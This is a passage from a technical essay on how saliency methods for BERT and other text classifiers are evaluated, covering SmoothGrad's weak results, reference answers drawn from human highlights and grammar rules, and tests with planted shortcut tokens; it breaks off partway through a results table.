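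### Classifiers, metrics and settings

Bartička trained four English classifiers: BERT-base (110 million parameters) and the smaller BERT-medium, BERT-small and BERT-mini (11 million). The three Czech classifiers were Czert, a BERT model for Czech; MiniLMv2, a multilingual model; and small-e-czech, a 14-million-parameter model of the related ELECTRA type. Each classifier had five separately trained instances, and the results below are averages over them. Only correct predictions with a probability of at least 0.6 counted, so that a classifier's mistakes would not lower a saliency method's score.

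On the film reviews, the metric is the share of the $k$ top-scored words that are also among the $k$ top-rated words. With $k = 1$, a sentence counts as a hit if the same word ranks first in both lists. The thesis also reports $k = 3$ and $k = 5$, but these separate the methods less well because chance alone gives 0.33 at $k = 5$.

The Czech metric is the fraction of an article's keyword positions that are among the 5, 10 or 15 top-scored tokens. If an article has ten keyword positions, even a perfect ranking gets only 0.5 for its top five tokens. Czech scores are therefore not directly comparable with English ones.

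The thesis took gradients of the probability instead of the logit, which multiplies each gradient by $p(1-p)$. This does not change the ranking for a plain gradient, but with SmoothGrad the factor varies from one noisy copy to the next. A copy that the classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 gets about 25 times the weight of one at 0.99, so the average favours copies in which the noise has made the classifier unsure. This is true of both versions of SmoothGrad, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

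### The results

The table shows top-1 overlap for the four English classifiers and the top-5 score for the three Czech ones. SmoothGrad used 50 noisy copies and KernelSHAP used 500 altered copies.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad times input | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.145 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.341 | 0.403 | 0.057 |
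| BERT-medium | 0.171 | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.066 |
| BERT-small | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.428 | 0.394 | 0.060 |
| BERT-mini | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.196 | 0.429 | 0.423 | 0.063 |
| Czert | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| MiniLMv2 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.292 | 0.190 | 0.104 |
| small-e-czech | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.217 | 0.155 | 0.054 |

On BERT-base, plain SmoothGrad found the top-rated word in 11.8% of sentences, about twice the rate of random guessing, and the plain gradient found it in 14.5%. The gap is small but probably real, since the standard deviation between trained instances was only 0.6 percentage points for both methods. On the Czech texts, the two methods scored about the same. Czert's scores of 0.162 and 0.169 differ by less than the usual spread between instances, and on small-e-czech SmoothGrad scored slightly higher.

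According to Bartička, SmoothGrad applies a Gaussian kernel to the gradients, which removes sharp peaks and makes the word scores more even. Methods do better on the metrics when their scores single out the right few words, so this smoothing gives plain SmoothGrad a low result. Multiplying by the embedding sharpens the scores again, because important words tend to have longer embeddings, and this produces the high result. On this view, plain SmoothGrad's low result is largely the fault of the test.

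### Do flatter scores lower the overlap?

Top-$k$ overlap depends only on the order of the scores. A method that gives three words 9, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one that gives them 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so flattening the scores can lower the overlap only if it also changes their order. The Czech metric sets negative scores to zero first, but this matters only if fewer than 15 tokens have positive scores, which is unlikely in articles of almost 300 tokens.

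The Gaussian kernel doesn't average across words, so it doesn't imply flatter scores. On photographs, Smilkov and colleagues reported that SmoothGrad made maps sharper. They judged this by eye on a sample of 200 images, so we can't infer from this what happens on text. It does show that SmoothGrad doesn't always even out scores.

Random error from averaging a limited number of copies seems to lower the score of SmoothGrad times input somewhat, but it doesn't explain plain SmoothGrad's low score. Smoothing might shrink the differences between words until they are smaller than this error, which would make the ranking of words partly random and reduce the overlap. If so, averaging more copies should raise the score. On BERT-base, SmoothGrad times input rose from 0.330 with 20 copies to 0.341 with 50 and 0.362 with 100. Plain SmoothGrad scored 0.125, 0.118 and 0.127 with the same numbers of copies,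 which shows no trend.

Averaging can also change the order of the words because opposing gradients cancel, and adding more copies does not undo this. This could explain the loss of 0.027 on BERT-base, but not the gap of 0.223 between the two versions of SmoothGrad, because the multiplied version starts from the same kind of averaged gradients.

The datasets and metrics have no general bias against smoothing, because SmoothGrad times input did better than gradient times input in all seven classifiers. On BERT-base, smoothing raised the score by 0.223 when the gradient was multiplied by the embedding and lowered it by 0.027 when it was not.

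The plain gradient already did poorly on BERT-base, scoring 0.145, and SmoothGrad was only a little worse. The harm done by smoothing therefore doesn't explain why both methods fell so far short of 0.341.

### What the embedding contributes

The second half of Bartička's explanation is that long embeddings restore the sharpness that smoothing removes. If so, gradient times input should score highest, since it uses the unsmoothed gradients and the same embeddings. It scored 0.118 on BERT-base, below the plain gradient and far below SmoothGrad times input. Multiplying by the embedding raised the unsmoothed gradient's score by 0.044 on BERT-small and 0.032 on BERT-mini, but lowered it on the other five classifiers. Embedding length may contribute to SmoothGrad's improvement, but it cannot be the main reason for it.

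BERT's normalisation step, which the previous section described, offers a better explanation for this pattern. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, studied what happens to gradient times input when it passes through layer normalisation. Let $R$ stand for a number multiplied by its gradient, with $x$ the numbers that go into the normalisation and $y$ those that come out. They proved that

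$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\delta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (They write it as $\epsilon$, the letter used here for noise.) With a variance of 0.002 and BERT's usual $\delta$ of $10^{-12}$, the factor in brackets is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. Practically nothing of the total gets through. Ali and colleagues call this a relevance collapse, and they propose to avoid it by treating the division in the normalisation as a constant when computing gradients.

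BERT normalises each token separately, so the collapse happens token by token. Write $x_i$ for a word's embedding, $q_i$ for the sum of its position and segment vectors, and $g_i$ for the gradient. Normalisation removes the scale of $x_i + q_i$, so the output has no slope in that direction:

$$g_i \cdot (x_i + q_i) = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad g_i \cdot x_i = -\, g_i \cdot q_i$$

The left side of the second equation is gradient times input. The word's embedding affects the right side only through the gradient. On BERT, one could therefore compute a word's gradient-times-input score from the gradient and the vectors that encode the word's place in the sentence, which makes the method's poor results much less surprising.

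Noise breaks this equality. In noisy copy $k$, the slope is zero in the direction of $x_i + \varepsilon_i^{(k)} + q_i$, where $\varepsilon_i^{(k)}$ is the noise on the token. Averaging over the copies gives

$$\bar g_i \cdot x_i = -\, \bar g_i \cdot q_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i^{(k)} \cdot \varepsilon_i^{(k)}$$

The last term has no counterpart in the unsmoothed method. It is the average rate at which the output rises as the noise on that token fades, which is the benefit of noise described in the previous section.

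Integrated Gradients also avoids this problem. With a baseline of zeros, it scales the word's embedding up from zero while the position vector stays the same, so it too measures the effect of the word becoming more prominent. With 50 steps it scored 0.282 on BERT-base. This fits the explanation, though we can't tell from the thesis how much of SmoothGrad's 0.341 comes from the new term. Repeating the runs with Ali and colleagues' modification would help, because it fixes gradient times input without adding noise.

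### Too much noise and a poor reduction

Bartička chose the noise levels by trying 5%, 15% and 25% on three instances of each classifier. The top-1 results on the film reviews show two separate problems.

| Classifier | Numbers per embedding | SmoothGrad at 5%, 15%, 25% | SmoothGrad times input at 5%, 15%, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 0.123, 0.058, 0.058 | 0.343, 0.116, 0.091 |
| BERT-medium | 512 | 0.143, 0.070, 0.065 | 0.410, 0.324, 0.277 |
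| BERT-small | 512 | 0.127, 0.073, 0.064 | 0.424, 0.354, 0.299 |
| BERT-mini | 256 | 0.152, 0.105, 0.077 | 0.406, 0.425, 0.385 |

The first problem is noise. At 15% noise, plain SmoothGrad on BERT-base scored no better than chance (0.058 against 0.056) and the multiplied version lost two thirds of its score, so the noise had evidently damaged the gradients themselves. Smaller models were less affected at that level, with BERT-medium and BERT-small keeping about four fifths of their multiplied scores and BERT-mini's going up slightly.

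This order matches the previous section's arithmetic, in which the length of a noise vector grew with the square root of the number of entries. At the same $\sigma$, the noise on a BERT-base embedding is about 1.7 times as long as on a BERT-mini embedding. The models also differ in depth, but that seems to matter less. Noise affected BERT-medium and BERT-small almost equally, although BERT-medium has eight layers and BERT-small has four, with embeddings of the same size. It affected BERT-small and BERT-mini differently, and these both have four layers but differ in embedding size. This is only a rough comparison, because $\sigma$ also depends on the range of each model's embeddings, which the thesis does not give.

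For BERT-base, the lowest noise level tried was the best, so an even lower one might be better. As the noise approaches zero, plain SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient, so the loss of 0.027 must eventually disappear.

The second problem is visible in the middle rows. At 15% noise on BERT-small, plain SmoothGrad scored 0.073, barely above chance, while SmoothGrad times input scored 0.354. So the averaged gradients still contained a lot of information about the top-rated words, but the signed mean did not capture it.

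A likely reason, given in the previous section, is that the entries of a gradient at BERT's word embeddings add up to zero, so their signed mean is only rounding error. This very probably applies to the thesis, which used Hugging Face's versions of the models. These normally apply the normalisation after the point where a program feeds in its own embeddings. The rounding errors are largest where the gradient is longest, but their signs are arbitrary, so a word with by far the longest gradient would come first about half the time and last otherwise. When Bastings and colleagues tested BERT on SST-2 with planted shortcuts, its gradients identified a single planted token in 99% of cases when reduced by length, but in 41% when reduced by signed mean, about the rate that arbitrary signs would produce.

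Bartička did not try a norm, but *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) uses one on the same kind of data. It applies SmoothGrad to SST-2 by taking the length of each token's gradient in every noisy copy and averaging the lengths. Lengths are never negative, so values cannot cancel within a gradient or between copies. The thesis's conclusion about plain SmoothGrad therefore does not apply to this version, which is also called SmoothGrad.

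A norm might not have scored well on the thesis's film reviews, though, because it has no sign. If the classifier labels "a clever comedy with a dull ending" positive, its output may still be most sensitive to "dull". A norm would then rank "dull" first, while the reference answer ranks it last. The metric would mark down a score that correctly reflected the classifier's sensitivity, which is a better argument against the test than the one about sharpness.

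### Which explanations are left

The signed mean is the best-supported explanation. It explains why the plain gradient also did badly, why extra copies made no difference, and why the dot product did so much better with the same gradients. Excessive noise probably explains the additional drop in score on BERT-base. Both are faults in the settings, as defined in the first section, and a user could correct them without changing the classifier or the test.

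Choosing the noise level on the test sentences is a weakness in the study, but it can't have caused the low score. Bartička tuned SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP on the same sentences used for the final results, while the plain gradient had nothing to tune, so any unfair advantage went to SmoothGrad. Choosing the best of three noise levels could also hardly produce a gap of 0.223, when trained instances of the same model differed by about 0.01.

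The reference answers may well have lowered every method's score. A classifier that sensibly relied on "not" would get little credit for it, and one that recognised articles by words outside the keyword list would get none. These flaws could explain why even the best method on BERT-base agreed with the annotators in only 40% of sentences. But to explain why one version of SmoothGrad scored almost three times as high as the other, they would have to affect the lower-scoring version far more. The mismatch between sign and reference answer could in principle do that, since the signed mean's signs are arbitrary, but the reduction would still be the original cause.

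It is also uncertain whether 0.341 reflects faithfulness. Each word has the same rating in every sentence, just as its embedding always has the same length, and SmoothGrad times input may score well partly for that reason. The thesis describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which could have shown whether the top-scored words affected the prediction, but it reports neither. A ranking by embedding length alone would also have been a useful control.

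### KernelSHAP and the length of a text

KernelSHAP was one of the best methods on the film reviews but one of the worst on the Czech news. With 500 altered copies, it had the highest score on BERT-base (0.403) but scored only 0.162 on Czert, below the plain gradient. With 100 copies, its score on Czert fell to 0.117.

Bartička suspected that the length of the texts was the cause. Film-review sentences average 24 tokens, while Czech articles average 292. KernelSHAP fits a linear model with one coefficient per token, so a longer text needs more copies. To test this, Bartička ran one instance of small-e-czech with larger numbers of copies, keeping the articles, keywords and metric the same.

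| Altered copies | Top-5 score | Copies per token (292 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.111 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 0.155 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.189 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.217 | 6.8 |

Random scores gave 0.052. The score hardly moved between 100 and 200 copies, where the linear model had more unknown coefficients than observations. It began to climb once observations outnumbered coefficients, and was still rising at 2,000 copies. A film-review sentence reaches the same 6.8 copies per token with about 165 copies. Bastings and colleagues similarly found that increasing the number of copies in LIME from 100 to 1,000 helped most on longer texts.

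The experiment covers only one trained instance, but the rise is steady and much larger than the usual differences between instances. It shows that at least half of the gap between KernelSHAP's original score and that of SmoothGrad times input came from the number of copies used. A reader who saw only the results for 100 copies could reasonably have concluded that KernelSHAP does not work on Czech news, or that the keywords were a bad reference answer, but neither conclusion would have been justified.

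More copies take more computing time. With 2,000 copies, KernelSHAP roughly matched the average of 0.217 that SmoothGrad times input had reached on small-e-czech with 50. However, each SmoothGrad copy also needs a gradient calculation. Integrated Gradients reached 0.286 on the same model with only 20 steps.

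## Reference answers taken from people, word lists and labels

Many tests of saliency methods take the reference answer from outside the model. In Bartička's thesis, it comes from word ratings and keywords supplied by people who never saw a classifier. In other tests, it may come from words that annotators highlighted, a rule of grammar, or the class labels of the texts. Such an answer can be used with any classifier, because nobody has to look inside one, but it is right only if the classifier uses the evidence that the test's designers expected.

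### Words that people highlighted

Researchers call a highlighted passage a rationale. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) defines it as a snippet of a text that supports its class, such as "great movie" in a positive review. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019), by DeYoung and colleagues, put seven datasets with human rationales into one format. The rationales are phrases in the film reviews and whole sentences in most of the other datasets. Annotators agreed well on all seven datasets. Their agreement shows that a second group of people would highlight much the same passages, but it is not evidence about any model.

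According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, annotators for one of the datasets were told to highlight the words in a question that justified the correct answer. Their highlights explain why a label is right, but a classifier may have reached that label in some other way. Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. The original highlights in the film reviews were not always complete, so DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller ones for part of the dataset. When highlights are incomplete, a method gets no credit for finding an equally good phrase that the annotators left unmarked.

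Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give a real example of a mismatch. They trained networks to sort posts from internet newsgroups by topic. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network could easily learn to treat the name as a sign of that topic. One saliency method marked "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics in a post, but the human annotator had not.

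A film's title can cause the same problem. Suppose nearly all training reviews of one film were negative, and the classifier has learned to rely mainly on the title. In a new review of that film, annotators highlight three critical words. A faithful method ranks the title first and the three words next. To compute average precision, a common metric, we find the share of highlighted words among those ranked up to and including each highlighted word, then average these shares. The faithful method scores (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.64, while a method that misses the title and ranks the three words first scores a perfect 1.

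Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used average precision to score saliency methods on three tasks. In e-SNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The other two tasks are judging the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. The researchers trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN) five times each. For the gradient-based methods, they reduced each token's vector to a single number in two ways, by taking its mean and by taking its length. The table shows results for BERT.

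| | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text | 27.4 | 834.9 | 20.5 |
| Highlighted tokens | 5.3 | 56.2 | 10.0 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |

The mean of gradient times input ranks words exactly as the dot product does, since it only divides the sum by the number of entries. It did far worse than the length of the same products. Averaging by itself does no harm, because the mean of the plain gradient did as well as its length on e-SNLI (0.614 and 0.615), and the two were also level on the CNN and the LSTM. This contradicts the explanation Atanasova and colleagues suspected, that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. The products kept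 their signs, so they could cancel when averaged. The plain gradient's entries were probably made positive first, as some software does by default, since otherwise they would have cancelled to zero at BERT's word embeddings.

Atanasova and colleagues also scored words with untrained networks, which had random weights. On e-SNLI, agreement with people's highlights was 0.502 for the trained LSTM's gradient lengths, 0.410 for an untrained LSTM's and 0.297 for random scores. More than half of the trained LSTM's lead over random scores therefore did not come from training. On the film reviews, the trained LSTM scored 0.108 and the untrained one 0.106. The untrained LSTM may score so close to the trained one because an LSTM's gradients depend on a word's position in the text, and people's highlights may cluster in certain positions. An untrained BERT scored 0.255 on e-SNLI, below random, so BERT's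 agreement with people came from training.

The study computes saliency scores for the correct class, even when the classifier predicted a different one. On the film reviews, the LSTM's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was only 0.567, so many of its explanations were for a class it had not predicted. There is no reason to expect these explanations to match the highlights.

Agreement with people is still useful if there is independent evidence that the model relies on the same words as people do. If deleting the words people highlighted nearly always changes a classifier's prediction, and deleting other words hardly ever does, then a method that ranks the highlighted words last has misrepresented that classifier. Someone has to establish this for each classifier, though, and most of the evidence would then come from the deletion experiment rather than from agreement with people.

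Even without such evidence, a high score is more informative than a low one. Agreement far above that of both random scores and an untrained network is unlikely to be accidental, and suggests that the people, the model and the method all picked out the same words. Low agreement could mean that the method misidentified the words the model used, or that the model used different words from the ones people chose. Atanasova and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that users probably find explanations easier to understand if they resemble human reasoning.

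### Words that a list or a rule of grammar picks out

A word list ignores context, so a faithful method scores worse against the SST ratings for ranking "good" highly when the classifier treats "not good" as a unit. Rules of grammar take context into account. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is plural, and "telescope" doesn't affect it. A network that correctly predicts "are" should therefore have relied on "children".

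Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They used three language models, which predict the next word of a text: an LSTM, a QRNN (a faster relative of the LSTM) and a transformer, the type of network BERT is. Predicting a word such as "vote" after "At the polling station people" depends on meaning as well as grammar. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's last layer with one trained to predict only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine. This turned each language model into a two-class classifier.

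The nouns before the predicted word are divided into cues, which match the correct word in number or gender, and attractors, which do not. If the model predicts correctly, a method passes when its highest-scored cue scores above its highest-scored attractor. If the model predicts wrongly, the attractor must score higher. The reference answer therefore depends on the model's own prediction, unlike human highlights.

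Ding and Koehn compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies, and Integrated Gradients, each multiplied by the embedding. They called this first test plausibility. To test faithfulness, they replaced nouns without changing the grammar, for example turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and measured consistency as the correlation between the scores before and after. The table gives both results for the two sets of artificial sentences. The consistency figures cover only cases where the model chose the expected form.

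| Model | Method | Number: pass rate | Number: consistency | Gender: pass rate | Gender: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient | 0.304 | 0.532 | 0.403 | 0.447 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.950 | 0.481 | 0.984 | 0.560 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.888 | 0.736 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| QRNN | Gradient | 0.511 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.566 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.707 | 0.166 | 0.790 | 0.184 |
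| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.797 | 0.448 | 0.768 | 0.499 |
| Transformer | Gradient | 0.723 | 0.367 | 0.781 | 0.545 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.895 | 0.604 | 0.994 | 0.775 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.849 | 0.521 | 0.806 | 0.542 |

On the transformer, SmoothGrad came first in every column. On the LSTM, it had the highest pass rate for number but the lowest consistency, and the same was true for gender on the QRNN. A study of an LSTM would therefore have recommended SmoothGrad if it measured only the pass rate, and Integrated Gradients if it measured only consistency.

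Ding and Koehn also compared each model's scores with those of a smaller copy trained to imitate it. SmoothGrad again had the highest correlations on the transformer, between 0.58 and 0.69 for expected predictions, but the lowest on the QRNN, between 0.01 and 0.14.

The consistency tests assume that the model's reasoning stays the same when "nun" becomes "woman". But a model might rely heavily on "nun" and rely on more of the other words when "woman" replaces it, and a faithful method would then give different scores. A method could also be perfectly consistent without using the model, for example by always giving the first word a score of 1 and the rest 0.

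The plain gradient's pass rate of 0.242 on the QRNN is also odd, because random scores pass half the time. Each of these sentences has one cue and one attractor, so reversing the sign of every score would raise the pass rate to about 0.76. The gradients contained information about gender, but multiplying them by the embedding usually gave it the wrong sign.

When Ding and Koehn used the length of the gradient instead of multiplying the gradient by the embedding, SmoothGrad lost its advantage. On the transformer it passed 65.4% of the number cases, against 67.1% for the plain gradient, and 43.7% of the gender cases, against 48.1%. This matches Bartička's results, in which noise helped only when the gradient was multiplied by the embedding. The previous section traced that to BERT's normalisation step. Normalisation can't be the only reason why noise helps gradient times input, though, because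 Ding and Koehn's LSTM has no such step and SmoothGrad still raised its pass rate on gender from 40.3% to 98.4%. Another reason may be that the output has levelled off at the original input, so the gradient there provides little information.

A grammatical rule can also be the wrong reference answer. Poerner and colleagues, who ran an earlier version of this test, give the example "few if any events in history", which takes the verb "are". The grammatical subject is "events", but "few" also signals a plural verb. If the model relies on "few", a faithful method ranks it first. Their version counts this as a miss because "few" isn't a noun. Ding and Koehn's version compares only "events" and "history". If the model uses neither, both words get low scores, and whether the method passes is mostly luck.

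### Texts spliced together from several classes

Poerner and colleagues wanted to avoid annotation. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each resulting document. If the network chose the class "electronics", the word that the saliency method scored highest should come from a post about electronics. They used newsgroup posts on 20 topics and positive or negative Yelp reviews of businesses, and trained five kinds of network on each dataset.

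On Yelp, gradient length did no better than chance. It scored between 0.61 and 0.70 on the five networks, against 0.66 to 0.70 for random choices. Gradient times input scored between 0.77 and 0.88. Atanasova and colleagues had found that gradient length did better than gradient times input when compared with human highlights on e-SNLI. This was true even on a CNN, where gradient length scored 0.600 and gradient times input 0.435. On the Yelp CNN, gradient length scored 0.68 and gradient times input 0.86.

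The likely reason is that a gradient's length has no sign, so it cannot distinguish evidence for one class from evidence for the other, and a spliced document contains strong evidence for both. In an ordinary positive review, most of the words that affect the output are positive, so losing the sign matters less. The best way to reduce the gradient to a single number therefore depends on the reference answer as well as the model, and a researcher can make either version of the gradient look bad by choosing the test.

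Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, developed the idea into a measure that uses every word's score. They joined two or four texts, half of them from a target class, and used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly when it read them separately. Evidence for the target class should lie in the target texts, and evidence against it in the others. Let $P$ be the total of the positive scores in a group of texts and $N$ the total size of the negative scores, with each text's scores divided by its length. Then

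$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

A faithful method can get less than full marks. For example, let the target class be "negative" and take two texts, "The plot drags though the camera work is lovely", labelled negative, and "A warm and funny film with a dull ending", labelled positive. Suppose the classifier treats "drags" as evidence for the negative class, with strength 3, and "dull" as weaker evidence for it, with strength 1. It treats "lovely" as evidence against that class, with strength 1, and "warm" and "funny" together as stronger evidence against it, with strength 3. A method that reports all this correctly scores (3 + 3) / (3 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. It loses a quarter of the marks because each review contains both praise and criticism. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge this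 limitation.

They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three datasets. On film-review sentences from SST-2, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.918 and LIME averaged 0.902. On a randomly initialised model, Integrated Gradients got 0.51, as it should. To check whether splicing distorts the scores, they joined copies of one sentence and compared the word rankings between copies. The rankings had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical.

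The plain gradient and gradient times input both scored about 0.5, which is chance. Mariotti and colleagues had reduced the gradients to a signed mean. DistilBERT normalises its embeddings as BERT does, so the entries of the gradient should cancel in the mean and give a score near chance. The result therefore doesn't show that the gradients contain no information. Using their length instead of the mean would not have shown this either, because it makes all scores positive, and such a method would still get about 0.5 if it found the decisive words in both groups of texts.

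### The sentence that contains the answer

For *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) took their reference answers from question-answering datasets, which give a question, a passage and the location of the answer in the passage. They had the model classify whether the passage answers the question. The sentence containing the answer should then be the most important one for a "yes". They chose the whole sentence because a model might recognise an answer by the words around it. If the question is about the capital of France, for example, "capital of France is" would be a better clue than "Paris".

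A faithful method can pick a sentence other than the one containing the answer. Suppose the passage reads "Marie Curie studied in Paris. She won her first Nobel Prize in 1903", and the question is when Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize. The date is in the second sentence, but a model needs the first to link "she" to Marie Curie. If the model depends more on the name, a faithful method will pick the first sentence, which counts as an error. Rychener and colleagues cite an estimate that 86.4% of questions in one of their datasets need only a single sentence, so this should affect a minority of cases.

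Their own check suggests a larger problem. They removed the answer sentence and recorded how the predicted probability changed. For one of their two models, which they had found to be almost always completely certain, the probability fell by 0.62 on average. Since each change was close to 0 or 1, the model must have still predicted "yes" in about 38% of cases. When they kept only the answer sentence, the probability fell by just 0.03 on average. The answer sentence was nearly always enough for a "yes", but in more than a third of cases other sentences were enough too, and it isn't clear that a method should get a lower score for choosing one of them.

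Rychener and colleagues added up the scores of all the words in each sentence and counted how often the answer sentence had the highest total. The test included SmoothGrad with five noisy copies.

| Method | Certain classifier | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.6% | 25.4% |
| Gradient | 74.7% | 91.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 61.0% | 91.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.7% | 85.9% |

Rychener and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad helped little because summing scores over a sentence already averages out the noise. This could explain why it made no difference on the second model, but not why it lost almost 14 percentage points on the first. Five copies are few, and the noise may also have been too strong for that model.

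The way word scores are combined into a sentence score also affects the result. Using the highest word score in each sentence instead of the total lowered the plain gradient's result on the first model from 74.7% to 66.3%. If the word scores are all positive, a total favours long sentences, so always choosing the longest sentence would have been a useful baseline.

### How text length sets the chance level

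Random scores got 0.079 on Atanasova and colleagues' film reviews and 0.573 on their tweets, so the same number can be excellent on one dataset and worthless on another. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose $r$ of the $n$ tokens in a text are correct and a method picks $k$ tokens at random. Each pick is correct with probability $r/n$, so the expected number of correct picks is $kr/n$. Dividing by $r$ gives the share of the correct tokens that the method recovers:

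$$\frac{1}{r} \cdot \frac{kr}{n} = \frac{k}{n}$$

This share does not depend on $r$, but the share of picks that are correct is $r/n$ on average. The table shows both shares for five random picks from a 20-token review with three correct tokens and from a 300-token article with six.

| Five random picks | 20-token review | 300-token article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number correct | 0.75 | 0.10 |
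| Share of correct tokens recovered | 25% | 1.7% |
| Share of picks that are correct | 15% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one correct pick | 60% | 10% |

A method that recovers 25% of the correct tokens therefore does no better than chance on the review but 15 times better than chance on the article. Letting $k$ grow with the text solves part of the problem. If the method picks a quarter of the tokens, 5 in the review and 75 in the article, random picks recover 25% of the correct tokens in both. But 15% of the random picks are still correct in the review, compared with 2% in the article.

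The size of the reference answer can change even within one dataset. *FiD-Ex* (2020) describes converting the highlighted phrases in ERASER's film reviews into whole sentences, which makes many more tokens count as correct. It also mentions that passages in BoolQ, another ERASER dataset, have more than 3,000 tokens, so five tokens picked at random would recover less than 0.2% of the correct ones.

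A system's overlap with human highlights can differ greatly between datasets. *Why do you think that?* (2020) lists results for a system by DeYoung and colleagues that was trained to find rationales. Its overlap, measured by an F1 score out of 100, was 81.2 on a fact-checking dataset, 41.2 on reading-comprehension questions and 14.5 on film reviews. Despite the low overlap on film reviews, it classified them about as well as the fact-checking examples (86.0 and 87.7).

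There is more than one way to correct scores for chance, so correcting them may not make them comparable. The next table compares the best method on BERT from Atanasova and colleagues, the length of gradient times input, with random scores. The last row shows what share of the distance from chance to a perfect score the method covered.

| | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
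| Score divided by chance | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Share of the possible gain | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The film reviews come last by the raw score, first by the ratio and last again by the share of the possible gain. Both corrections are valid, but they measure different things, so anyone who claims that a method "works better on short texts" needs to specify which correction they used.

Comparing two methods on the same texts avoids this problem because both face the same chance level. Poerner and colleagues defend their test on these grounds, conceding that their reference answers are imperfect and that nobody should take the absolute scores too literally, but arguing that comparisons between methods remain valid. That holds if errors in the reference answers affect all methods about equally, but not when one method gives signed scores and the other doesn't, as with the two versions of the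 gradient on Yelp.

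## Tests in which the right answer is planted in the data

Researchers can insert artificial tokens that decide each text's label, train a classifier on the modified data, and check that it has learned to use those tokens. They then know which tokens a saliency method should rank highest before they run it, instead of having to guess which evidence the classifier uses.

### How to plant a shortcut

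Bastings and colleagues set out a protocol with six steps.

1. Choose a type of shortcut. With a *single token*, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. With a *token in context*, "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third token, "contoken", is also in the text. With an *ordered pair*, "#0" and "#1" both occur and whichever comes first decides the label.
2. Draw texts at random from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label as the shortcut dictates, whatever the text says. Add these texts to the real ones.
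3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another, of the same design, on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first should score close to 100% and the second about 50%.
5. Run each saliency method on the first classifier.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

Step 2 ensures that the classifier can predict the label only from the token, not from the rest of the text. A glowing review containing "#0" is labelled negative about half the time before the token is considered, and always afterwards. For the two-token shortcuts, the team also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts, without changing their labels, so that a classifier couldn't treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

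The texts came from SST-2, from IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and from Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. Three shortcuts for each source made nine test sets. Every classifier trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on its synthetic test, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Training on mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

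The main metric is precision, the share of planted tokens among the $k$ top-scored ones, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts. The second metric, mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other fifteenth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 15.

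### What the methods found

Each cell below gives precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Integrated Gradients and the signed mean use logits, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies.

| Model and method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
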